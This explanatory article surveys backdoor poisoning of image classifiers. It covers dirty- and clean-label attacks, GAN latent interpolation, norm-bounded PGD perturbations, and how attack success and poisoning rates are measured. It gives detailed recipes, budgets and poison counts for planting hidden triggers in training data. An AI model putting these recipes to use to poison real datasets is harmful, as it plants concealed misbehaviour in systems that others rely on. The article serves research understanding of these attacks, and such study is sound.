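# Poisoned training images made with GANs, autoencoders and bounded perturbations: how they work and how often they succeed without a defence

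## Backdoor poisoning and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "truck". It learns from a training set, a large collection of labelled images, by adjusting its parameters so that its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters some of the training images so that the finished model behaves normally on ordinary pictures but outputs a label of the attacker's choice whenever a certain pattern appears. The planted behaviour is the backdoor, the pattern is the trigger, and the chosen label is the target class.

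Suppose the target class is "bird" and the trigger is a small black-and-white square in the corner of the picture. The attacker adds the square to some training images of frogs and trucks and, in the simplest version, changes their labels to "bird". The victim then trains a model on the whole set in the usual way. Nothing in a picture of a truck predicts the label "bird" except the square, so the model learns to associate the square with the label. Once the model is in use, the attacker can put the square on any picture and the model outputs "bird". Testing on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the model's accuracy on them barely changes.

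Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in this form in *BadNets* (2017). Their first test used MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. The trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They tried all 90 ways of making the model misclassify one digit as another, and each backdoor worked on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A second test used photographs of US traffic signs, with triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored models classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with a picture of a bomb, and 93.7% of those with a flower. Gu and colleagues then stuck a yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

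### What the attacker controls

Those figures come from a setting that favours the attacker. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim outsources all of the training, so the attacker could change the data, the labels and the training settings, or even set the model's parameters by hand. They used some of this control in runs where training on the poisoned digits converged only after they changed the step size and batch size. Someone who only contributes images to another person's dataset cannot change the training settings or the parameters.

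Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied this weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. The attacker knows neither the victim's model nor its training data and can add only a few images. They attacked a face recognition system, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. As the trigger, they pasted purple sunglasses onto faces, and they changed each image's label to the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. Adding 57 of these images gave the attack a success rate above 90%.

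The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines terms for these differences. "Training data control" is the power to insert or modify training samples, while "model control" is power over the model's parameters. A "label limit" means that the attacker cannot choose the labels of the poisoned samples. NIST also notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of the testing data as well as the training data. The poison has no effect until someone gives the finished model an input containing the trigger.

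Attackers who only supply data also differ in how much they know. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, mostly assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, assume an attacker who has examples of the target class and some public images of other things. Both kinds of attacker typically train a surrogate model, which stands in for the victim's model while they design the poison.

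An undefended success rate is how often the trigger works when the victim trains normally on the poisoned data, with no filtering, detection or repair. However, a quick look at the data takes very little effort and is likely to expose relabelled images.

### Why the labels matter

Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each. Turner and colleagues reproduced Gu and colleagues' patch attack on this dataset and found that about 75 mislabelled images were enough to make the backdoor very effective. But a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work, reports how easily a victim could notice such images.

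Researchers trained a classifier on only 1,024 clean images, then used it to check a full training set that contained 100 poisoned images. They ranked every image by the probability that the classifier gave to its label. They inspected the 300 lowest-ranked images by eye and found over 20 of the poisoned ones. A random sample of 300 images would have contained 0.6 on average.

Removing those 20 or so images would not stop the attack, because nearly 80 would remain and about 75 are enough. But a person who has seen twenty plainly mislabelled images, each with the same square in the corner, will keep looking for more.

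An attacker can avoid wrong labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This is called a clean-label attack, while the version that changes labels is called a dirty-label attack. With an ordinary patch, the clean-label version hardly works. Turner and colleagues tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and only one passed 50% success, even with 25% of the class (1,250 images) poisoned. Their explanation is that a picture of a bird labelled "bird" already contains everything the model needs to classify it. The patch appears on a minority of the birds and adds almost no information, so the model learns little from it.

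Zeng and colleagues measured how much less often a backdoor attack succeeds when the poisoned images keep their correct labels. They tested the patch attack and the "Blend" attack of Chen and colleagues, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture. They ran each attack with correct labels and with changed labels, using the same number of poisoned images.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack | Dirty-label success | Clean-label success |
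|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | Patch | 88.12% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 | Blend | 77.99% | 1.40% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | Patch | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PubFig (faces) | 3 of 12,454 | Blend | 30.17% | 1.55% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 of 100,000 | Patch | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 50 of 100,000 | Blend | 0.47% | 0.52% |

On CIFAR-10, keeping the labels correct lowers the success rate of either attack by more than 76 percentage points. This drop should not be used, as it often is, to represent the general difficulty of clean-label poisoning, because it depends on the dataset and the number of poisoned images. With 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, the relabelled version happens to work and the correctly labelled version does not. On Tiny-ImageNet the relabelled version fails too, so there is no comparable drop.

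Zeng and colleagues found that patches on correctly labelled images do implant a backdoor on CIFAR-10 once about 70% of the target class carries them. However, the model then starts to need the trigger to recognise the class at all. When Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class using their own improved attacks, the model misclassified every image of that class that lacked the trigger. A victim who compared accuracy class by class would notice this immediately.

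A clean-label attacker who wants to use only a modest amount of poisoned data has to do more than add a patch. The attacker can make the rest of the image harder to learn from, so that the trigger becomes the easier cue, or design a better trigger. Both require changes that a person would not find odd, which attackers make with generative networks or small, calculated pixel perturbations.

### GANs, autoencoders and norm limits

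A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes in either a real training image or a generated one and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is real. In the notation of *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), G is the generator, D the discriminator, x a real image and z the random numbers, and the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

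min over G, max over D of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average over many samples. Training adjusts D to raise the sum, by giving real images probabilities near 1 and generated images probabilities near 0, and adjusts G to lower it, by producing images that D rates as real. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal outcome, in which generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and D always outputs one half. The classical convergence guarantees do not hold for actual neural networks, so generated images may not match that distribution. An attacker wants a GAN for its latent space, the space of short codes z from which G makes images. Moving gradually from one code to another changes the image gradually, with fairly plausible images along the way, whereas averaging the pixels of two photographs produces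 an image that looks like a double exposure.

The two halves of an autoencoder work together. An encoder compresses an image to a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. Ordinary training makes the rebuilt image match the original as closely as possible. Attackers keep the architecture but train it to output a perturbation, a set of pixel changes made for the input image, which they then add to that image. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes one such method in its comparisons, an attack by Luo and colleagues that generates a separate trigger for each image. A patch is easier to recognise because it is the same on every image.

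A norm limit caps how far a poisoned image may depart from the original. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it amounts to a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. Subtract the original list from the altered one and the result is a list of changes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, a measure of the total size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is simply the largest single change. The perturbation budget ε is the most that the attack allows:

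‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image and x′ the altered one. The choice of norm matters, because the two disagree about what counts as a big change. Raising all 3,072 values by 16 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 16 and an ℓ2 norm of about 887. Turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ∞ norm of 255 and an ℓ2 norm of about 442. A limit of ℓ∞ ≤ 16 therefore permits the faint change to the whole picture and forbids the single white pixel, and a limit of ℓ2 ≤ 500 does the opposite.

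Papers often write an ℓ∞ limit of 16 as 16/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Clipping is an easy way to enforce such a limit. Zeng and colleagues improve their trigger in small steps and, after each step, clip every value to between −ε and +ε, where ε is the limit. The same kind of limit defines the usual adversarial example, which is an image with a small change computed to make an already trained model misclassify it.

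### Counting successes

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Papers differ on which images they count. Turner and colleagues define it as

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test image, y is its true label, t is the target class, T is the operation that adds the trigger, and f is the trained model. The condition after the bar excludes images whose true class is t, because the model should assign them to t even without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues also exclude them. Two of the attacks they compare against can redirect only one source class to the target, so for those they count only images of that class. A given success rate for these two attacks is therefore a narrower result than the same rate over nine classes.

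Yu and colleagues average over images of every class, the target class included. With ten equal classes, an attack that does nothing at all still scores about 10%, and Yu and colleagues give this as the reason why defended models in their tests bottom out around there. Converting between the two counts takes one line. Let a be the success rate on the nine other classes, and assume that triggered images of the target class always stay in the target class. The inclusive rate is then

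(1 + 9a) / 10

so that a 50% success rate on the nine classes reads as 55%. The inflation is trivial for strong attacks and ruinous for weak ones. Yu and colleagues report 93% for their own attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model, which corresponds to about 92% on the other nine classes. They report 12% for a trigger of random noise within 16/255, and that corresponds to about 2%. More classes also dilute the effect: with 100 equal classes it can add one point at most, and with the 1,283 people in the face data of Chen and colleagues it would add less than a tenth of a point.

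*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) uses a stricter measure, the targeted misclassification rate, which counts a success only if the model classifies the untriggered image correctly and the triggered version wrongly. This excludes images that the model would have misread anyway, which usually makes little difference for a good classifier; Zeng and colleagues measured an ASR of 0.44% on a CIFAR-10 model with no backdoor. The measure has a larger effect on the highest possible score, because Jin and colleagues divide by all the test images, including those that the model gets wrong without a trigger. A model with 93% accuracy on the untriggered test images therefore cannot score above 93% even if the trigger never fails, whereas the formula of Turner and colleagues would give the same attack 100%.

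Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85. Their results also depend a good deal on the kind of test image. In one attack, the trigger is a whole photograph of one face, and the test images are copies of that photograph with random noise added. This attack succeeded with five poisoned images. The sunglasses trigger, which had to work on anybody's face, took 57.

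### Counting poisoned images

Papers also use different denominators for the poisoning rate. Turner and colleagues state it as a share of the target class, while others state it as a share of the whole training set. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so poisoning 300 images in one class is a rate of 6% by the first measure and 0.6% by the second.

| Work, on CIFAR-10 | Rate as stated | Images | Share of one class | Share of training set |
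|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.05% of the training set | 25 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Jin and colleagues (lowest dose) | 5% of the source class | 250 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Turner and colleagues (middle dose) | 6% of the target class | 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| Yu and colleagues (main test) | 1% of the training set | 500 | 10% | 1% |

A poisoning rate can be a percentage of one class or of the whole training set. In CIFAR-10, 6% of one class is 300 images, fewer than the 500 in 1% of the training set. A clean-label attack on one CIFAR-10 class can poison at most 10% of the training set, because at that point every image of the class carries the trigger. Dirty-label attacks can use images from any class, so they don't have this limit. Gu and colleagues wrote that their digit attack succeeded with "only 10%" of the training data poisoned, a share equal to an entire class in CIFAR-10.

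## Interpolating between classes with a GAN

To make a patch work on correctly labelled images, Turner and colleagues first alter each image so that it is hard for a model to recognise without the patch. An altered picture of a bird must still look like a bird to a person.

### Why hard images teach the trigger

Training lowers a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model currently gives to an image's label. With this loss, each image pushes up its label's score with strength 1 − p, so images that the model gets badly wrong change its parameters most. An easy bird image with p = 0.95 pushes with strength 0.05, while a hard one with p = 0.20 pushes with strength 0.80, sixteen times as much. If all the hard bird images carry the same square and no other images do, the model can quickly lower their loss by relying on the square.

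Turner and colleagues tested this by poisoning 300 automobile images, using small calculated pixel changes to make them hard to classify, and tracking the model's loss on those images throughout training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end, even though the model classified ordinary test images well. The model was therefore relying on the trigger to classify the poisoned automobiles correctly. The other nine classes gave the same result. These images were made with pixel perturbations, not a GAN, so the test supports the general principle more directly than it supports the GAN attack.

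An attacker can also look for hard images instead of making them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Wicked Oddities*, ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by how badly a trained model did on them. They put a trigger of faint stripes on 10% of the class, choosing from a harder part of the ranking each time, and the success rate rose with the difficulty.

That ranking requires a model trained on every class, so they also tested an attacker who has data from only the target class. This attacker uses an existing network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, to extract features from each image, then picks the images whose features differ most from those of their 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The table gives success rates with 10% of the target class poisoned. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

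| Trigger | CIFAR-10, random images | CIFAR-10, hard images | GTSRB, random images | GTSRB, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45.01% | 92.14% | 5.80% | 8.47% |
| Blend | 37.55% | 60.86% | 41.54% | 47.85% |
| Stripes | 60.54% | 85.42% | 48.07% | 56.07% |

For each dataset, the images in the two columns differ only in how the attacker chose them, so this is good evidence that difficulty matters. Difficulty isn't always enough, though. The patch still fails on traffic signs, possibly because a network trained on ordinary photographs identifies hard traffic signs poorly. Researchers have kept using the idea. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that rank images by loss, by the size of the parameter change they cause, or by how often the model misclassifies them after classifying them correctly.

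### Finding a code for a photograph

An attacker who chooses hard images can use only those already in the class. With a GAN, the attacker can take any image of a bird and move it a little towards another class.

Turner and colleagues used a Wasserstein GAN. In place of the discriminator it has a critic, whose score for an image can be any number. With D now standing for the critic, the two networks compete over

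min over G, max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]

Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between the average scores of real and generated images, and adjusts the generator to close it. The critic could widen the gap without limit if its score could change arbitrarily fast between similar images. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, prevent this by measuring how steeply the score changes at random points on the straight lines between real and generated images, and penalising the critic when the steepness differs from 1. They also update the critic five times for each generator update.

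Gulrajani and colleagues' method makes GAN training more reliable. They trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small images, once as standard GANs and once with their method. 88 designs reached a modest threshold for image quality only with their method, and one reached it only as a standard GAN. Turner and colleagues used the public code from this work. They trained each GAN on only the two classes they wanted to interpolate between, because this improved the images and the reconstructions. They later reported similar results from a single GAN.

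A generator turns codes into images, but the attacker starts with an image and needs its code. Finding one is called GAN inversion. For a photograph x₁ of the target class, the attacker looks for

z₁ = arg min over z of ‖x₁ − G(z)‖₂

which is the code whose generated image is nearest to the photograph in ℓ2 norm. The search starts from some code, generates its image and compares it with the photograph. It then works out how to change each number in the code to bring the two closer, and takes a small step in that direction. Turner and colleagues took 1,000 steps of size 0.1, leaving the generator itself unchanged throughout. They took the procedure from Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, who accept whatever code the search returns, since nothing guarantees that it is the nearest one.

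The attacker does the same for x₂, an image from another class, and gets z₂. Poisoning 300 images, each with its own partner, takes 600 searches and 600,000 steps in total. A faster option is to train an encoder, a network that outputs a code directly. However, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *GAN Inversion* that encoders generally reconstruct images less faithfully and sometimes turn a face into a different person's.

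### Moving part of the way

With both codes in hand, the attacker mixes them and generates an image from the mixture. Turner and colleagues print the formula as

x′ = G(τz₁ + (1 − τ)z₂)

where τ is a number between 0 and 1. This conflicts with their own figures. In the figures, τ = 0 is the reconstruction of the original image and τ = 1 is the reconstruction of the image from the other class, but the printed formula gives the reverse. Both the 2018 and 2019 versions contain the mismatch, and Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, repeat the formula as printed.

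The figures must be right about what the experiments did. Turner and colleagues settled on τ = 0.2, and under the printed formula that would produce an image most of the way to a truck with the label "bird". The formula that matches the figures is

x′ = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

From here on, τ therefore means the fraction of the way from the target-class code to the other code.

Real codes are long: the CIFAR-10 generator of Gulrajani and colleagues takes 128 numbers. The arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the search gives the bird the code (1.0, 0.5) and the truck the code (−1.0, 2.5). At τ = 0.2 the mixture is

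0.8 × (1.0, 0.5) + 0.2 × (−1.0, 2.5) = (0.6, 0.9)

The two codes are about 2.83 apart, and the new code is about 0.57 from the bird's, a fifth of the way to the truck's. The formula as printed would give (−0.6, 2.1), which is four-fifths of the way to the truck's code.

In the GAN's last step, the generator turns (0.6, 0.9) into a picture. The attacker then adds the trigger, a black-and-white square of 3 × 3 pixels, to the bottom right corner and keeps the label "bird". Because the square goes on last, it stays sharp even if the rest of the picture is blurry.

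None of these steps involves a classifier, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model or train a surrogate for it. The attacker needs images of two classes and enough computing power to train a GAN.

### What the reconstruction loses

Reconstructing an image with the GAN changes it even at τ = 0, where the attacker hasn't moved it towards the other class. Turner and colleagues describe their reconstructions as "noticeably different" from the originals.

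Part of the loss comes from the generator. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a generator with 128 inputs can produce only a small part of all possible images, and a given photograph will usually lie outside that part. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) reconstructed photographs of churches and bedrooms and found that the generators left some things out completely, such as large human figures and fences, instead of drawing them badly. They also scored how closely the amount of each type of object in generated bedrooms matched real ones, with lower scores being better. A Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty, the type used in the backdoor attack, scored 428.4, against 85.2 and 22.6 for two newer designs. Bedrooms are more complicated than CIFAR-10 pictures, so the size of the gap may not carry over.

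The search causes losses too. The distance between G(z) and the photograph doesn't fall smoothly towards a single lowest point as z changes. Bau and colleagues found that searches over z quickly get stuck at codes that no small step can improve, even when much better codes exist elsewhere. They also found that deeper generators are much harder to invert, so switching to a newer generator would not by itself solve the problem.

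An attacker could get a closer match by letting the search adjust more numbers. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Faithful Reconstruction and Editability* (2023) reports that this makes the reconstruction more accurate but weakens the connection between the code and what the GAN has learned about images. That connection makes the pictures between two codes look plausible, so a near-perfect copy of the bird could be a worse starting point for interpolation. *Image Inversion* (2025), a survey, still describes accuracy, ease of editing and low computation as competing aims.

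The total change to the photograph is the sum of the reconstruction error and the effect of moving the code:

x′ − x₁ = [G(z₁) − x₁] + [x′ − G(z₁)]

The method does not limit the size of either bracket. τ fixes how far the code moves, but the resulting change in the pixels depends on the generator and on the pair of images. Two bird images poisoned at τ = 0.2 can therefore differ from their originals by very different amounts, and τ cannot be converted into a perturbation budget ε. The attacker can measure the change afterwards and discard the worst images. Jalal and colleagues use a similar cut-off in a different setting, rejecting any image that is too far from its reconstruction. This limits the distortion in the remaining images but leaves fewer to poison.

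### Why τ = 0.2

Turner and colleagues tried τ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Larger values gave more successful attacks but more distorted pictures. They chose 0.2 because images made with values up to 0.2 typically still looked like their labels, and because it was the smallest value that clearly beat a patch on untouched photographs in their test on the deer class. Below 0.2, the attack did about as well as that patch. The reconstruction error therefore seems to make the picture look worse without making the model rely on the trigger.

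Turner and colleagues counted a poisoned image as plausible if it fit its label, even if it was visibly altered or a poor picture. They argue that standard datasets already contain many poor images, so one more will not stand out as long as its label fits. To test this, they poisoned 300 airplane images and inspected the twenty whose labels were least likely according to a classifier trained on clean data. Many of the GAN images were heavily distorted, but none was clearly mislabelled. In the 2019 version they add that every image they inspected at τ = 0.2 was consistent with its label.

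The people who designed the attack made these judgements, not independent inspectors who didn't know what to expect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes the approach more critically, as "reducing the image quality". A victim who checks only whether the labels fit would probably miss the poisoned images, but could easily find them by comparing them with the original photographs. Even without the originals, several hundred blurry airplanes with the same square in the corner might look suspicious.

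### Blending pixels instead

A GAN is a lot of work if simply mixing two photographs would do. Turner and colleagues tried this as well, for an attacker who has no generative model:

x′ = (1 − τ)x₁ + τx₂

Here the attacker takes a weighted average of the pixels directly, so a pixel value of 200 in the bird and 50 in the second picture becomes 170 at τ = 0.2. The second picture was a random one from CINIC-10, a dataset with the same image size and classes as CIFAR-10. The CINIC-10 pictures used in this test came from ImageNet.

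Blending was generally less successful than GAN interpolation, but it still beat the ordinary patch on correctly labelled images. Its advantage over the patch fits the hard-to-learn principle, since a faint overlay also makes a bird harder to recognise. GAN interpolation's advantage over blending may not be due to the latent space, because the two attacks drew their second images from different datasets and only the GAN images had reconstruction errors. A cleaner test would use the same image pairs for both methods and blend the GAN reconstructions of each pair.

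Blending also guarantees a limit on how much each pixel value can change, which GAN interpolation does not. Two pixel values can differ by at most 255, so at τ = 0.2 no value can move by more than 51. This ℓ∞ limit is loose enough to allow a visible ghost of the second picture across the whole image.

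## Perturbations bounded in the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm

The second method of Turner and colleagues also makes target-class images hard to learn, but it changes their pixels directly instead of passing them through a GAN. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier and, for each image to be poisoned, looks for the nearby image on which the surrogate does worst:

x_adv = arg max over x′ of L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

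Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the surrogate's parameters, L the loss, and p either 2 or ∞, depending on the norm. This search holds θ fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas ordinary training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed images. The attacker then adds the trigger to x_adv and keeps the label y.

The result is an adversarial example, but the victim's model receives it during training instead of afterwards. At test time the attacker doesn't need this perturbation and only adds the trigger to an ordinary photograph.

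The abbreviation "AE" can stand for either "adversarial example" or "autoencoder". The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ variants use adversarial examples, not autoencoders. The attacker uses the surrogate's loss to compute each image's perturbation separately, and does not train a network to output it. Turner and colleagues mention variational autoencoders only as another kind of generative model with a latent space.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks code* (2019) includes altered copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, one for each perturbation budget, in which every image is already harder to classify but has no trigger. A script replaces a chosen share of the target class's images with their altered versions, then adds the trigger and checks that all the labels are unchanged. The perturbations therefore stay the same throughout the victim's training.

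### One step of projected gradient descent

The search for x_adv uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as a general way to find adversarial examples. Each step uses the gradient, which gives how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises, to move the image in a direction that raises the loss. If the total change then exceeds ε, a projection replaces it with the nearest change within the limit. The method is called descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

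Write g for the gradient, δ for the change made so far and α for the step size. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) sets out the standard step and projection for each norm:

ℓ∞: add α · sign(g), then clip every entry of δ to between −ε and ε

ℓ2: add α · g / ‖g‖₂, then replace δ with ε · δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂)

For example, a picture has only three pixel values, (100, 150, 200), and the budget is ε = 6. Earlier steps have changed the picture by (2, −5, 2), which is within the limit in both norms, and the gradient is now (0.06, −0.03, 0.02). The step size is 3 for ℓ∞ and 7 for ℓ2. A real attack would take much smaller steps, but these keep the numbers round.

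| | ℓ∞ limit of 6 | ℓ2 limit of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Change so far | (2, −5, 2) | (2, −5, 2) |
| Step | (3, −3, 3) | (6, −3, 2) |
| Change after the step | (5, −8, 5) | (8, −8, 4) |
| Size in the relevant norm | 8 | 12 |
| Change after projection | (5, −6, 5) | (4, −4, 2) |
| New picture | (105, 144, 205) | (104, 146, 202) |

The ℓ∞ step uses only the sign of each gradient component, so all three values move by the same amount, even though the loss is three times as sensitive to the first as to the third. Only the second value then exceeds the limit, so the projection clips it from −8 to −6 and leaves the others unchanged.

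The ℓ2 step moves each value in proportion to its gradient. The total change then has a norm of 12, twice the limit, so the projection halves all three entries. The second value ends up closer to its original than before the step (−4 instead of −5), although lowering it further would have raised the loss. This happens because the ℓ2 limit applies to the combined change, so the larger change to the first value leaves less room for the second. The ℓ∞ result has an ℓ2 norm of about 9.3, which exceeds the ℓ2 limit.

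A real attack also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 255.

The sign step makes sense if the loss is roughly linear over small changes. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show for the linear case that when each value may move by up to ε, the best choice is to move every value by the full ε in whichever direction helps. The gain is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, which in the example above is 6 × 0.11 = 0.66. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of three, so thousands of tiny effects can add up to a large change in the loss.

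The attack recomputes the gradient after every step because real networks are not linear over the whole budget. Turner and colleagues took 100 steps of size 1.5ε/100. With an ℓ2 budget of 300, each step has length 4.5 and the path can be up to 450 long, so the attack can reach the boundary and then move along it. A single ℓ∞ step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation and is usually weaker.

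A search like this could get stuck at a poor solution, as the search for GAN codes often does. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The restarts ended at many different points, but the loss at those points was nearly the same. This suggests that an attacker loses little by running the search only once per image, although there could still be a much better image that PGD never finds.

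Poisoning 300 images this way takes 30,000 steps, compared with 600,000 for the GAN inversions. The amount of work per step differs between the two methods, and here the attacker must first train a surrogate instead of a GAN.

### Converting between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets

For an image with n values, the two norms of any change δ are related by

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values, so √n is about 55.4. If every value changes by 8, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is 8 × 55.4, or about 443. An ℓ2 norm of 300 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 300 / 55.4, or about 5.4 levels per value on the 0 to 255 scale. The table converts the six budgets that Turner and colleagues tried.

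| Budget | Largest possible ℓ2 norm | Largest possible root-mean-square change | Largest possible change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ≤ 300 | 300 | 5.4 | 255 |
| ℓ2 ≤ 600 | 600 | 10.8 | 255 |
| ℓ2 ≤ 1,200 | 1,200 | 21.7 | 255 |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 8 | 443 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 16 | 887 | 16 | 16 |
| ℓ∞ ≤ 32 | 1,774 | 32 | 32 |

The ℓ∞ ≤ 8 budget therefore allows a larger total change than the smallest ℓ2 budget but a much smaller change to any single value, so no single conversion factor makes results in the two norms comparable. The ℓ2 norms given for the ℓ∞ budgets are upper bounds, because a perturbation within ℓ∞ ≤ 8 reaches an ℓ2 norm of 443 only if every value changes by the full 8.

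An ℓ2 budget of 300 on the 0 to 255 scale is about 1.18 on the 0 to 1 scale. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tests CIFAR-10 classifiers against changes of 0.5 in ℓ2 norm and 0.03 in ℓ∞ norm, or about 128 and 7.7 on the 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ2 budget of 300 is more than twice that paper's 128, while the ℓ∞ budget of 8 is close to its 7.7.

The trigger does not count towards any of these budgets, because the attacker adds it after the search has finished. A black-and-white square of 3 × 3 pixels covers 27 values, and on a mid-grey background it changes each of them by about 127. That change alone has an ℓ2 norm of about 660, more than double the budget for the rest of the picture. The bound on an "ℓ2-bounded" poisoned image therefore covers only the perturbation made before the attacker adds the trigger, and the finished image can be much further from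 the original.

### Choosing the surrogate

Turner and colleagues did not use an ordinary classifier as their main surrogate. They used classifiers hardened by adversarial training, one trained against ℓ2 changes for the ℓ2 attack and one trained against ℓ∞ changes for the ℓ∞ attack. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, adversarial training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

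with δ inside the allowed budget. The inner maximisation is the same attack as before. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images against the current parameters, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This is expensive, since every update needs its own round of attacks.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a toy problem to explain how adversarial training changes what a model relies on. Each example has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are almost pure noise but have means slightly on the label's side of zero. With 3,072 weak features, means about 0.072 from zero and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier learns to use it. But an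 attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.15 away from the label moves the means to the other side of zero, and the classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

If real images resemble this toy problem, the easiest way to raise an ordinary surrogate's loss is to shift thousands of faint cues that people don't notice. An adversarially trained surrogate mostly ignores those cues, so PGD has to change features that people do notice. At large ε, the bird starts to look like an animal or object from another class. Tsipras and colleagues found that such changes produce clean transitions between classes, similar to those from a GAN. At large ε, the pixel method therefore produces images similar to the GAN method's halfway images, but it starts from the real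 photograph rather than an imperfect reconstruction.

Visible features of another class in a poisoned image should make the backdoor stronger. For example, training on an image of a bird with some frog-like features, a square in the corner and the label "bird" teaches the model to give the square more weight than the frog-like features. The attacker needs the model to do the same when the square later appears on a real frog, so that it classifies the frog as a bird.

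The advantage depends on the budget. Turner and colleagues found that the two kinds of surrogate had similar success rates at an ℓ2 budget of 300 but differed greatly at 600. They chose 300 for their main attack, so at that setting an attacker could probably have skipped adversarial training. The toy problem suggests why an ordinary surrogate is good enough there. The weak features belong to the data, so any classifier trained on similar data will tend to use them. A perturbation that reverses them will therefore make the image harder for the victim's model too.

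### The result with 75 images

With an ℓ2 budget of 300, poisoning 75 images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the training set) gave Turner and colleagues a success rate above 50% on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ordinary patch on correctly labelled images was ineffective with fewer than 300 poisoned images, so the perturbation makes a large difference. The dirty-label patch attack is very effective with 75 images, so keeping the labels correct still makes the attack less effective.

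Turner and colleagues chose this budget by looking at both the images and the success rates, as they did for the GAN method. At the largest budget in each norm, the perturbation often changed the apparent class of the image, but at the middle budgets it rarely did. At the smallest, they saw no substantial difference from the originals even side by side, unlike with the GAN images. They also poisoned 300 airplanes with the ℓ2 attack and repeated the check with a classifier trained on clean data. Only one of the 300 was among the twenty training images with the least likely labels, and its label looked correct. The same caution applies as before, because the people who designed the attack made these judgements themselves.

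The experimental setup favoured the attacker in other ways too. The trigger was the fully visible square, and the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had the same training data. The victim also trained without data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images.

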